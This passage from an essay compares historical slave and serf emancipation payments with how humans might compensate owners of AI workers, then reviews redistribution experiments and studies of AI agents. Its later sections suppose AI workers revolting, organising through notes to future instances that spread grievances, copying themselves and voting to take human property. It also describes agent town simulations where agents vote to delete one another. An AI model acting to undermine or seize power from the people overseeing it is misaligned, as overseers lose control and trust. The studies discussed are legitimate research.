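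Parliament had reasons to act quickly. Tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica had rebelled at the end of 1831, and the authorities executed the revolt's leader, Samuel Sharpe. According to MoneyWeek's *28 August 1833*, inquiries afterwards drew attention to the owners' brutality and the risk of further revolts. But many slave owners and their allies sat in Parliament and could obstruct a bill that gave them nothing.

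The owners won compensation by arguing from precedent. Ekama, Fourie and colleagues (2020), in *When Cape Slavery Ended*, report that supporters of payment treated property in people like property in land, and warned that no property would be safe if the state took one kind without paying. Assadi expects the same fear to stop AIs from taking human property. In Britain it didn't stop the state from taking the owners' property, but it helped them get paid.

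The government guarded against inflated claims. The *Slavery Abolition Act, 1833* (Irish Statute Book) divided the money among 19 colonies in proportion to the number of registered slaves in each, multiplied by the average price there over the eight years to the end of 1830. Owners couldn't change past prices, and they couldn't import more people to claim for, because Britain had banned the slave trade in 1807.

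At those prices, the enslaved people were worth about £45 million to their owners, which makes the compensation rate 0.44. Some fear of abolition may already have lowered prices in the 1820s, in which case the true rate was lower. In the Cape Colony, where appraisers valued each person, the total value was about £3 million and owners were due £1.247 million, a rate of 0.42. Some owners received a lower rate because the state paid an average sum for each class of worker. One received £178 for seven people valued at £569. Cape owners also had to collect the money in London, so many sold their claims to agents at a discount.

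The freed people provided the second part of the compensation through unpaid labor. Children under six became free at once, but everyone else had to serve an "apprenticeship" of four to six years. According to King's Collections, apprentices worked for their former owners without pay for three-quarters of the working week. They earned wages for the remaining quarter and could use their savings to buy their freedom early. The system ended in the West Indies after four years, on August 1, 1838, according to History of Parliament's *1833 Slavery Abolition Act* (2024).

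This labour can be valued roughly by assuming that an enslaved worker brought in 10 percent of his or her price each year, about the return that Goldin uses for American slavery. Three-quarters of that for four years is worth 24 percent of the price at an interest rate of 10 percent. Adding this to the cash raises the compensation rate from 0.44 to about 0.68, so the apprentices supplied roughly a third of what their owners received. The full six years would have raised the rate to 0.77.

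Taxpayers supplied the money over a much longer period. Anson and Bennett (2022), in *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835–43*, report that the government borrowed £15 million through a group of financiers led by Nathan Mayer Rothschild and Moses Montefiore, and paid the other £5 million in government stock. They traced £3.4 million of this stock and found that the recipients had sold almost all of it by 1844. Like the Irish landlords, the owners had been paid and no longer depended on the state to keep its promises.

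The government kept replacing the loan with new bonds. According to HM Treasury's *Freedom of Information Act 2000* (2018), a letter answering a member of the public, the government redeemed the last of these bonds on February 1, 2015. Full Fact says nobody knows how much of the original loan was still outstanding then, because investors could have taken their money back earlier. Whatever the amount, British taxpayers in 2015 included descendants of the people whom the abolition act had freed.

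### Other countries that paid in cash

France ended slavery in its colonies after the revolution of 1848 and paid owners about £5 million, according to Beauvois's *Compensation as a Driving Force for Abolition*. That was about £20 per person for roughly 250,000 enslaved people, compared with £25 in the British colonies. France required no apprenticeship. Enslaved people in Martinique rebelled in May, before the official decree arrived, and the governor freed them immediately.

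In 1847 Denmark announced that slavery in its Caribbean islands would end in twelve years, but a revolt on St Croix ended it a year later. The Danish state still paid the owners about £0.2 million. In both cases the rebels ended unpaid labour, but the owners still got cash because it came from a treasury in Europe, which the revolts couldn't reach.

The Netherlands paid slaveholders about £1 million in 1863, including 300 guilders (about £25) for each enslaved person in Suriname. The people freed there had to work under contract for another ten years, although they received wages and could choose their employer. Much of the Dutch government's money at the time came from crops it forced peasants in Java to grow, so their work helped fund the compensation.

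In April 1862, during the Civil War, the US Congress freed about 3,000 people in Washington, D.C. It didn't need a state's consent because it governed the district directly. It paid loyal owners an average of about $300 for each person freed, which Goldin puts at slightly less than half the 1860 price. She thinks owners accepted so little because they feared losing everything otherwise.

### When the freed people paid

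Many of the earliest abolition laws cost taxpayers nothing. Pennsylvania's law of 1780 freed nobody who was already enslaved. Children born to enslaved mothers after the law passed became free only after working for the mother's owner for 28 years, which *Slavery in the United States* describes as a typical term in the northern states. Beauvois puts the age of freedom between 14 and 25 under similar laws in Spanish America.

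Robert Fogel and Stanley Engerman (1974) called this kind of reform "philanthropy at bargain prices". They found that owners gave up very little, because most of a child's value to an owner came from the years before freedom. Children began to earn more than their keep at about eight, and by their mid-twenties they had repaid the full cost of their upbringing. Interest made the later years worth even less. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the right to own a 28-year-old who would sell for $1,000 was worth only $69 at that person's birth.

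Some owners avoided even this small loss. New York had 20,343 enslaved people in 1800, the year after it passed its free-birth law. Goldin calculates that natural growth would have raised the number to about 29,000 by 1820, but the census counted 10,088. Owners had freed some of the missing 19,000 early, abandoned others as children and smuggled some to the South, where they could still sell them as slaves for life.

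Russia's reform of 1861 freed the serfs at once, but they had to buy most of the land they farmed. Officials set the price of a plot by treating its yearly dues as 6 percent interest on that price, so dues of 9 roubles implied a price of 150. The state advanced 80 percent of this. The landlord got 120 roubles, mostly in bonds, and the peasants owed the state 7.20 roubles a year for 49 years. The whole village was responsible for the debt (Finkel, Gehlbach and Olsen, 2015, *Does Reform Prevent Rebellion?*), and nobody could leave without paying off a full share.

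This method often charged peasants for more than the land. Where the soil was poor, serfs had paid much of their dues from crafts and trade, so the price of a plot included part of the value of their labour. By one widely used estimate, the state advanced 867 million roubles for land with a market value of 648 million. Landlords who sold their bonds often got about a quarter less than face value, which brings their compensation down to roughly the market value of the land. The peasants were still paying when the tsar cancelled the debts after the uprisings of 1905.

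Haitians paid their former owners despite having won their freedom in a revolution. Enslaved people there rebelled in 1791, and Haiti declared independence from France in 1804 after defeating a French army. In 1825 France sent warships and demanded 150 million francs for the former colonists in return for recognising Haiti's independence. Haiti borrowed from French banks to pay the first instalment, so it owed money to both the colonists and the banks.

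France later reduced the total to 90 million francs, about £3.6 million. Even the original sum would have covered only about a tenth of the 1789 value of the colonists' property, so the compensation rate was well below 0.1. The debt still burdened Haiti for generations. Human owners who lost everything in a revolt might likewise recover something decades later if a powerful state took up their claims.

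### Why the United States did not buy out slavery

Goldin estimated that buying the freedom of everyone enslaved in the United States in 1860 would have cost the federal government $2.7 billion at market prices. If the government had paid with 30-year bonds at 6 percent interest, it would have needed about $195 million a year in taxes, or $7.25 for each white American, about 5 percent of average income. If southerners had also been refunded their share of the tax, everyone else would have paid $9.66 each.

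The war cost much more, and about 618,000 soldiers died. *The Economic Cost of the American Civil War* (Goldin and Lewis, 1975) estimates its direct cost at $6.66 billion in 1860 dollars, including military spending, destroyed property and the lost earnings of the dead and wounded. The North's share alone was $3.37 billion, more than the price of the buyout.

Goldin and Lewis also compared actual consumption with what it might have been without the war, and found a total loss of $14.7 billion. This broader figure includes some effects of emancipation itself, including up to $2 billion from freed people choosing to work fewer hours, which benefited them. The buyout would also have been mainly a transfer from taxpayers to owners, whereas most of the war's cost was waste.

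The bargain could have saved both sides a great deal, but it failed for several reasons, the first being its size relative to the government's budget. Britain's payment was less than half of one year's government spending, while the $2.7 billion price in the United States was more than forty times what the federal government spent in 1860. The yearly cost of the bonds would have been about three times the federal budget. Nobody in 1860 knew how expensive the war would be, and many people on both sides later expected it to be short.

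Southern owners also saw little reason to sell. Slave prices rose by about 5 percent a year after inflation during the 1850s, according to Goldin, so buyers evidently expected slavery to last. Ransom, in *Causes, Costs and Consequences*, puts the owners' investment at about $3 billion, or 12 to 15 percent of all American wealth. Ransom reports elsewhere that slavery supplied 23 percent of white people's income in the states that formed the Confederacy. The owners controlled their state governments, which had authority over slavery, whereas British planters had to accept a decision made in London.

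Money may not have mattered most to slaveholders. Econlib's *Slavery Compensation and the Limits of Economics* argues that Confederates would probably have refused any price, because white southerners later maintained segregation for a century despite its economic cost. If they wanted to dominate black people, a payment equal to the value of enslaved people's labour would not have been enough. Some human owners might also refuse to free AI workers, even if the price fully covered their financial loss.

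In March 1862 Abraham Lincoln asked Congress to help pay for gradual abolition in any state that agreed to it. The offer was meant for the border states, the slave states that had stayed in the Union. He calculated that 87 days of war spending would cover $400 per person to free everyone enslaved in Delaware, Maryland, Kentucky, Missouri and the capital. A bill in the House of Representatives offered $300 per person in 30-year bonds.

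Lincoln met the border-state congressmen in July and warned them that the war would destroy slavery anyway and leave slaveholders with nothing. Most of them rejected his plan because they thought it too expensive and doubted that Congress would provide the money. The plan offered $300 for an enslaved person priced at just over $600, so an owner would gain financially only if the chance of otherwise losing everything was more than about half. Many owners still thought the chance was lower.

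Lincoln was right. Maryland and Missouri abolished slavery themselves before the war ended, and a constitutional amendment abolished it in Kentucky and Delaware in December 1865, all without compensation. Another amendment in 1868 prohibited future payment to former owners. Owners may have their best chance of a good price while the outcome is still uncertain, but they are also most likely to refuse an offer then.

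### Brazil in 1888

Brazil gave slaveholders a long delay but no final payment. An 1871 law freed the children of enslaved mothers but let owners keep them working until they were 21. Owners could instead hand a child to the state at age eight in return for a bond, but very few did.

In 1887 enslaved people in Brazil began leaving the plantations in large numbers, and army officers asked the government to stop using soldiers to catch them. By then, many planters in São Paulo were hiring European immigrants, whose passage the state subsidised. In May 1888 parliament freed everyone still enslaved, officially about 700,000 people, and gave the owners nothing. Compensation would have bought little, since so many people had already freed themselves. Planters kept asking for it, and in 1890 a new republican government ordered the burning of slavery records, which made claims harder to prove.

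The delay was still worth a lot. At an interest rate of 10 percent, someone who used a worker's labour from 1871 to 1888 received about 80 percent of the value of owning that labour forever. The table leaves out the value of such delays.

| Emancipation | Compensation rate | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| British colonies, 1834 | 0.44 in cash, about 0.7 with apprenticeship | Taxpayers and the freed people |
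| Russia, 1861 | About 1 for the land | Former serfs |
| Washington, D.C., 1862 | Just under 0.5 | Federal taxpayers |
| Haiti, from 1825 | Well below 0.1 | Haitians |
| Southern United States, 1865 | 0 | Nobody |
| Brazil, 1888 | 0 | Nobody |

### How Russia's reform increased unrest

Tsar Alexander II freed the serfs partly because he was afraid of them. In 1856 he told the nobles of Moscow that the state should abolish serfdom before the serfs did so themselves. Finkel and colleagues found that emancipation at first made rebellion more likely, the opposite of what the revolt models predict from a concession to the poor.

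Finkel and colleagues coded 3,775 events between 1851 and 1871 from a chronicle of peasant unrest that Soviet historians had compiled from state archives. Slightly less than half of Russia's peasants lived on land belonging to the state or the royal family. They weren't serfs, and the 1861 reform did not directly affect them. Finkel and colleagues compared the change in unrest among these peasants with the change among the landlords' peasants. A bad harvest or a change in record-keeping that affected both groups equally would not create a difference between them.

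The most common form of unrest was refusal, for example to work for the landlord or to accept the terms of the reform. Among the landlords' peasants, refusals in 1861 and 1862 were 720 percent higher than in the previous decade, rising from about one a year in an average province to more than nine. Refusals by other peasants did not change significantly. Theft and violence by the landlords' peasants also increased, by about two incidents a year per province. The army used more than 80 regiments to restore order, and after 1862 refusals fell to about a fifth below their level before 1861.

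Officials may have watched former serfs especially closely during the reform and so recorded more of their protests. But the same pattern appeared when Finkel and colleagues used only events from an archive that mainly holds the files of the political police, who were active throughout the period.

Of 387 disturbances linked to emancipation in 1861 and 1862, 350 were about peasants' dissatisfaction with its terms. The state had too few officials to divide the land itself, so it let landlords draw up the charters that fixed each village's plots and payments, and the landlords favoured themselves. By the start of 1863, peasants had refused to sign about half of the 73,195 charters, but these took effect anyway. Unrest over the terms was worst where soil was fertile and where village communes had experience of organising work together.

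In a later book, Finkel and Gehlbach describe a reform as an implicit contract. People judge what they receive against what the government seemed to promise, and may rebel if local elites deliver less. Many Russian peasants had expected to get the land for free, and some concluded that the landlords were hiding the tsar's real decree.

Most landlords were still compensated despite the unrest. Peasants got much better terms in nine western provinces, but that was after many Polish nobles there joined a rebellion in 1863 and lost the tsar's protection. AI workers might react as the Russian peasants did if humans declared them free and then let the owners set the price of the hardware the AIs needed. They could also compare their terms far more quickly than Russian villages could.

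### Buying AI workers and buying human property

Emancipation could serve as a precedent for two different payments. A state might pay humans to free the AI workers they own, or it might pay humans to give up land and capital, which would probably cost much more.

In the earlier example based on Hanson's growth model, an AI worker earns 400 a year and its hardware costs 400 a year to rent. A human who owned both could free the worker and rent it the hardware for 400. The owner's income would stay the same, so there would be no loss to compensate. The owner would lose income if the worker's model was better than its rivals and the worker earned more than its running costs.

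American slaveholders had much more to lose because labour was scarce. The economist Evsey Domar argued that serfdom in Russia arose for the same reason. Peasants could leave for empty land, so nobles needed the law to hold them. Where workers are plentiful and have nowhere else to go, landowners can keep them without serfdom. When the tsar freed the serfs of Estonia and Latvia between 1816 and 1819, he gave them no land, and they remained dependent on their former lords as hired labourers. AI workers who had to rent everything from humans could end up similarly dependent.

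Paying for each freed AI would also encourage owners to make more of them. If the state offered 100 for every worker, an owner could make a million copies just before the law took effect and claim 100 million. Britain avoided this problem because it had a register of enslaved people, based payments on past prices and had already banned imports. A state that wanted to compensate AI owners might need to fix the number of eligible workers before announcing the scheme, or pay for each model regardless of how many copies it had.

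A free-birth law would be simpler, but it might give AI workers almost nothing. At an interest rate of 10 percent, 28 years of service gave an owner about 93 percent of the value of permanent ownership. If the interest rate matched the 45 percent growth rate in Hanson's model, seven years would give the owner the same share. Most AI workers would probably be obsolete before then and unable to earn their running costs, so freedom would be worth little to them.

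Payments for land and capital would be much larger. In the society of 100, the workers are already free, and the human still gets half of all income from property. British planters kept their estates after emancipation, and the £20 million compensated them only for the people they had enslaved. Except for Russia's, these emancipations therefore provide little evidence about how much it would cost to buy land from humans.

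The freed people also had no say over the compensation in Britain or Russia. Parliament and the tsar settled it with the owners before the reform took effect. Humans who owned AI workers could likewise settle their compensation before AIs got the vote. But if an AI majority had to approve a buyout of human land, the owners would be negotiating with the buyers, who would have less reason to be generous.

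### Who is owed compensation?

The main moral objection to paying slave owners is that the money went to the wrong party. Beauvois points out that people at the time regarded the owners as victims of a loss, although the owners had taken other people's freedom and labour. In 1833 the American Anti-Slavery Society declared that if anyone deserved compensation for abolition, it was the enslaved. No British owner had to pay the freed people for their past work, and the freed people received nothing from the £20 million in compensation.

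The enslaved would have been owed a much larger sum. The Conversation's *Tory MP's historic family links to slavery raise questions about Britain's position* (2023) cites an estimate by the Brattle Group, a consulting firm, that Britain should pay £18.5 trillion. That is more than seven times the country's yearly output and exceeds an official estimate of the value of everything in Britain. It covers loss of life and liberty, personal injury and mental suffering as well as unpaid labour. Such totals depend heavily on how one values these harms and adds interest over two centuries, but even a small fraction of this one would be far more than the owners got.

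Defenders of the payment argue that it bought freedom sooner. Anson and Bennett describe it as part of the compromise that helped secure abolition. If the owners' allies had delayed the bill by five years, more than 800,000 people would have stayed enslaved that much longer. Slaveholders in the southern United States were paid nothing, and slavery there ended three decades later, after a terrible war.

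This argument is strong where owners can block a reform, as they could in Britain. It is much weaker for Brazil in 1888, where slavery was already collapsing. Even where it justifies paying owners for their consent, it gives no reason not to pay the freed people as well for the wrong done to them. The argument is least convincing when the victims provide the money, as British apprentices and Haitians did.

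AIs that had worked without pay might make a similar claim against their owners. If their labour was worth only the cost of their hardware and power, and the owners had paid for both, they would be owed little in back wages. They could claim more only for other harms, such as the deletion of workers against their wishes. An AI majority that bought land from humans could deduct such claims from the price, especially if the sellers had bought the land with money earned from unpaid AI labour.

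## Experiments on redistribution with people and with AI agents

Voting models are hard to test on real countries because elections mix taxes with many other issues, most voters don't know how incomes are distributed, and the rich can lobby. Economists can remove these complications in a laboratory by giving volunteers unequal incomes and letting them choose a tax with real money at stake. More recently, researchers have put AI agents into similar situations, giving them jobs, managers and laws to write.

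### Laboratory elections over a flat tax

Agranov and Palfrey (2015), in *Equilibrium tax rates and income redistribution*, tested Meltzer and Richard's model on 228 students in Los Angeles. In every round, each group of five voters chose a flat tax, and then each voter decided how much to "work" by picking a number between 0 and 25. More work earned more money but had a rising cost. The five voters shared the tax revenue equally.

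The voters earned different amounts per unit of work. In the less unequal groups, the five pay rates were 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18. In the more unequal groups, the top rate was 35 instead of 18. A selfish voter facing a 50 percent tax should work only 60 percent as much as with no tax, so even the poorest voter doesn't want a tax above 62 percent. The table shows the tax that would leave each voter best off.

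| Voter's pay per unit of work | Best tax in a less unequal group | Best tax in a more unequal group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 62% |
| 6 | 54% | 59% |
| 10 (median voter) | 28% | 53% |
| 14 | 0% | 37% |
| 18 or 35 | 0% | 0% |

The model therefore predicts taxes of 28 and 53 percent. On average, the groups chose 26 and 50 percent, which is within the margin of error. The results differed little whether the voters proposed rates themselves, with the middle proposal taking effect, or chose between two candidates who earned money only by winning. Agranov and Palfrey found almost no evidence that voters cared about one another's incomes.

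In another laboratory election, run by Grosser and Reuben, the median voter was poor and taxes did no damage. The model predicts a 100 percent tax in that case, and the groups chose rates close to it.

Unlike most citizens, these voters knew everyone's pay rate, had practised for ten rounds at different tax rates, and could work out their earnings with an on-screen calculator. AI workers could probably do such calculations easily, so they might vote more like these students than like the people in Milanovic's surveys. But the top earner in a group of five couldn't lobby the others or move money abroad, and the average student took home only about $32.

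### Earned and unearned income

Voters may be more willing to tax income that they think nobody earned. Durante, Putterman and van der Weele studied this in *Preferences for Redistribution and Perception of Fairness* (2013) with 336 Brown University students in groups of 21. Incomes ranged from $0.11 to $100, in proportion to American incomes before tax. Each student chose a flat tax, and one randomly drawn student's choice applied to the whole group, so the results measure what individuals wanted rather than what a majority would have passed.

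Each student first chose taxes as an outsider whose own pay didn't depend on the incomes being taxed. The students chose a separate tax for each of four ways of assigning those incomes.

| What determined incomes | Average tax chosen by outsiders |
|---|---|
| Chance | 49% |
| Average income in the area where the student grew up | 45% |
| Skill at the computer game Tetris | 38% |
| Score on a general knowledge quiz | 37% |

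Outsiders taxed income more heavily when it came from luck or family background than when it came from performance. They also chose lower taxes when a quarter of the revenue would be lost. In most sessions a higher tax cost the outsider money, yet students in those sessions gave up an average of $2.25, about a tenth of their expected pay, to make other people's incomes more equal.

In seven of the sessions, students later learned their rank and could choose again, this time with their own income subject to the tax. Those in the top half chose an average tax of 21 percent, and those in the bottom half chose 83 percent. Whether the income was earned no longer made a systematic difference. Fairness still had some influence, since about a third of the students who would have done best with no tax chose a tax anyway.

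A rentier's income, especially from inherited property, is more like the income that depended on where a student grew up than like a quiz prize. AI workers who did nearly all the work would have an obvious reason to call it unearned. But even a human who built a fortune through hard work might get little protection from having earned it. The students who knew their rank mostly chose the tax that paid them best, and AI workers would know that they were poor and the human was rich.

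### What voters know about their own rank

People often misjudge how they rank against others. In Durante and colleagues' experiment, students predicted their rank before taking the quiz and playing the game. Half of the predictions were too high and fewer than a third were too low. A voter who overestimates their income in this way will want a lower tax than is in their interest.

*Biased Perceptions of Income Distribution and Preferences for Redistribution* (2013), by Guillermo Cruces, Ricardo Perez-Truglia and Martin Tetaz, reports similar mistakes in a household survey in Buenos Aires. The researchers told a random selection of people where their household really ranked by income. Those who had overestimated their rank then asked for more redistribution.

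Learning about inequality in general seems to matter less. In *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?* (2015), Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues used online surveys to give Americans information about inequality. People became much more concerned about it but barely changed their views on most taxes and benefits, partly because they didn't trust the government. The estate tax, which falls on large inheritances, was an exception. Support for it doubled when people learned how few families paid it.

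Of the taxes in that survey, the estate tax most resembles a targeted tax on human owners. Many Americans apparently opposed it because they thought their own families might have to pay it. AI workers would be unlikely to make that mistake about a tax that only humans paid. If every copy earned the same subsistence wage, they would also have no reason to overestimate their rank.

### Destroying income out of anger

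In the revolt models, the poor rebel only if they expect to gain, but people in laboratory experiments don't always behave this way. In *Emotional Hazard in a Power-to-take Experiment*, Ronald Bosman and Frans van Winden (2002) let one player claim any share of another player's earnings. The second player couldn't refuse, but could destroy some or all of those earnings before the first player took them.

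A purely selfish player would never destroy anything as long as there was something left to keep. Some players did so anyway, mostly when the first player claimed a large share, and they usually destroyed everything. They also reported more irritation and contempt towards the first player.

Anger could make the society of a million more dangerous for its one human than the revolt model suggests, because angry workers might revolt even though they would probably lose from it. But they would be risking their existence, while the players risked only what they had earned in the experiment. A revolt also takes many participants, whereas a player could act alone.

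### AI agents and tedious work

Nobody knows whether future AI workers would feel anything like anger, but current models can write as if they did. In *AI seems to turn Marxist after overwork, top researchers find*, Lichtenberg (2026) traces one experiment to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where a few agents wrote about Marxism and others upvoted their posts. The researcher Jeremy Nguyen suggested that agents might adopt such views because they did a lot of work for no reward.

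Nguyen tested the idea with Alex Imas and Andy Hall in Free Systems' *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, published in February 2026 by a research lab that Hall founded. They ran 3,680 sessions with three models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model played "Worker C" on a team of four and summarised a technical document. The researchers varied four things:

- The manager either accepted the work quickly with clear feedback, or rejected adequate work through five or six rounds without explaining what was wrong.
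- Pay was either equal or unequal. If it was unequal, the reason was performance, a coin flip or a bias in favour of a system that a human operated.
- The manager was either respectful or curt.
- Some agents received a warning that poor performers might be "shut down and replaced", and others heard nothing about consequences.

Afterwards, the agents rated political statements on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The repeated revisions had the clearest effect, lowering all three models' ratings of the system's legitimacy by about 0.1 to 0.3 points. The rating for "Society needs radical restructuring" changed most.

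The effect was largest in Claude Sonnet 4.5, at 0.6 standard deviations. If that was a shift of 0.3 points, the standard deviation of Sonnet's answers was about half a point, so even a small change stood out. After the tedious work, Sonnet also supported redistribution and labour unions more, criticised inequality more, and agreed more strongly that AI companies should treat their models fairly. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which both started out more progressive than Sonnet, showed none of these other changes.

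Pay made no large difference, even when a coin flip decided it. This doesn't fit Nguyen's suggestion about reward, but the agents learned what they had earned only after finishing the task and had no chance to spend it before the survey. Low pay would matter more to an AI worker that needed the money to stay in existence, so the result may offer rich humans little reassurance.

Imas, Hall and Nguyen think a model takes on a persona that fits its situation, so tedious work leads it to write like someone who complains about such work online. They don't claim that the models had real grievances. Interviewed for Gilson's *A 'Radical' Lab Races to Study AI's Impact on Democracy* (2026), Hall compared the overworked agents to a typical Reddit user who is very sceptical of American capitalism. He also said the lab still has to find out whether these attitudes affect what agents do. Some agents wrote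 things suggesting they knew they were in a study, which makes it harder to predict how they would behave in a real job.

An agent's persona normally disappears at the end of a session. In a smaller follow-up, the researchers asked agents to write a note for a future instance in a different setting. The notes rarely mentioned politics but usually described the working conditions. In one, Gemini 3 Pro advised the reader to "remember the feeling of having no voice". New agents then read the notes and did the easy version of the task. Those who read notes from overworked agents expressed more radical views on average, even though they had been treated well themselves.

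Notes like these could help AI workers organise, because a million copies that read the same note might all change their views at once. An employer could read or delete the notes, but Free Systems warns that heavy filtering might also remove what makes the agents good at their jobs.

The current models in these surveys have no income or property to protect, so at best they resemble the outsiders in Durante and colleagues' experiment, who considered fairness. Students with their own money at stake chose very differently. An AI worker that could lose its savings or its existence might choose as those students did, and its opinions might depend less on how its last task went.

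### Laws that AI agents drafted

AI agents produce more detailed ideas about property when they write their own rules. In *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) asked models from six families to draft constitutions for an imaginary community of AI agents. In each of 40 sessions, a single model played six or seven characters, including a Libertarian, a Communitarian and a Pragmatist, who made proposals, debated them and voted. The sessions produced 627 clauses.

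One of the five main topics was a guaranteed minimum of computing power, a kind of basic income for AI workers that would take more computing power with every new copy. One clause would let an agent spend at most 2 percent of its computing power per day on copying itself. It would also require approval from 70 percent of the agents in charge of resources for anything beyond routine maintenance.

Another clause has all agents put 2 percent of their idle computing power into a common pool, although it also calls this contribution voluntary. The rate is much lower than the taxes in the voting models. Agents with spare capacity would contribute most of the pool, because a worker on a subsistence wage would rent little more computing power than it used.

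A clause from a Mistral model gives agents the right to form "collective bargaining units". Copies of an AI could use this right to form the wage cartels that Hanson considered, but rival copies could still undercut them.

Ricaud and Galushko compared the clauses with human constitutions and digital-rights laws. The clause on collective bargaining was taken almost directly from human law, while those on shared resources were among the furthest from it. The models often left out details that would matter in a real dispute. They wrote 86 clauses about ending an agent's existence, but only 18 specified who may do it. Remedies such as restitution or compensation appeared in only 10 of the sessions. If AI workers wrote rules about human property this way, they might promise owners "due process" without saying which court would hear a case or how much owners would be paid.

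The instructions described a virtual world that AIs owned and humans visited, so the models didn't have to decide what to do about rich humans. Only 13 of the 40 constitutions include provisions about humans. The results also depended heavily on the model. One model family devoted half of its clauses to freedom of thought and expression, while another devoted only 12 percent, so a developer's training choices could affect what an AI electorate wanted from human owners.

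### AI agents with money and votes

In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) put 100 AI agents with unequal wealth in a simulation of a tourist district in Pokhara, Nepal. The agents worked shifts, bought food and talked to one another. Some owned businesses and could set prices and wages.

Runs with twelve times as many tourist arrivals had more than four times the business revenue but almost the same wages, so the owners kept the gains. Human workers might have asked for a raise or gone on strike. The agents did not protest, but this is weak evidence that AI workers would tolerate inequality, because at least 94 percent of their attempts to invite somebody to talk failed, so they could hardly have organised.

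The agents also seemed to have little use for money. Regmi and colleagues gave 20 randomly chosen agents 5,000 rupees each. After about two weeks of simulated time, the agents still had almost 97 percent of the money, whereas people usually spend between 20 and 50 percent of a windfall. But these agents couldn't spend money on copying themselves, so the result doesn't test Shulman and Bostrom's prediction of insatiable claims.

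Neither Regmi and colleagues' agents nor the simulated households in *From Heard to Lived Opinions* (2026) vote on taxes. The households receive a basic income and pay a tax under a fixed rule, with the poorest paying nothing and the richest paying twice the base rate. In *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026), agents elect leaders, who propose policies for a shared resource, but each agent decides how much of it to harvest.

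*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) gives agents more power over one another. Any agent at the town hall can propose a rule, a new division of credits or the deletion of another agent, and the proposal passes if 70 percent of the eligible agents there approve. This threshold wouldn't protect the human in the society of 100, where the workers have 99 percent of the votes.

Akkil and colleagues ran five such worlds for 15 days with the same roles and starting conditions. Four used a single model each: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini. The fifth used a mixture of models. The outcomes ranged from stable government to the collapse of the whole population. They ran each world only once, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

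Agents also behaved differently in the mixed world than they did among agents built on the same model. If that holds for larger societies, a developer couldn't be sure that its AIs would respect human property just because they had done so in tests with copies of themselves.
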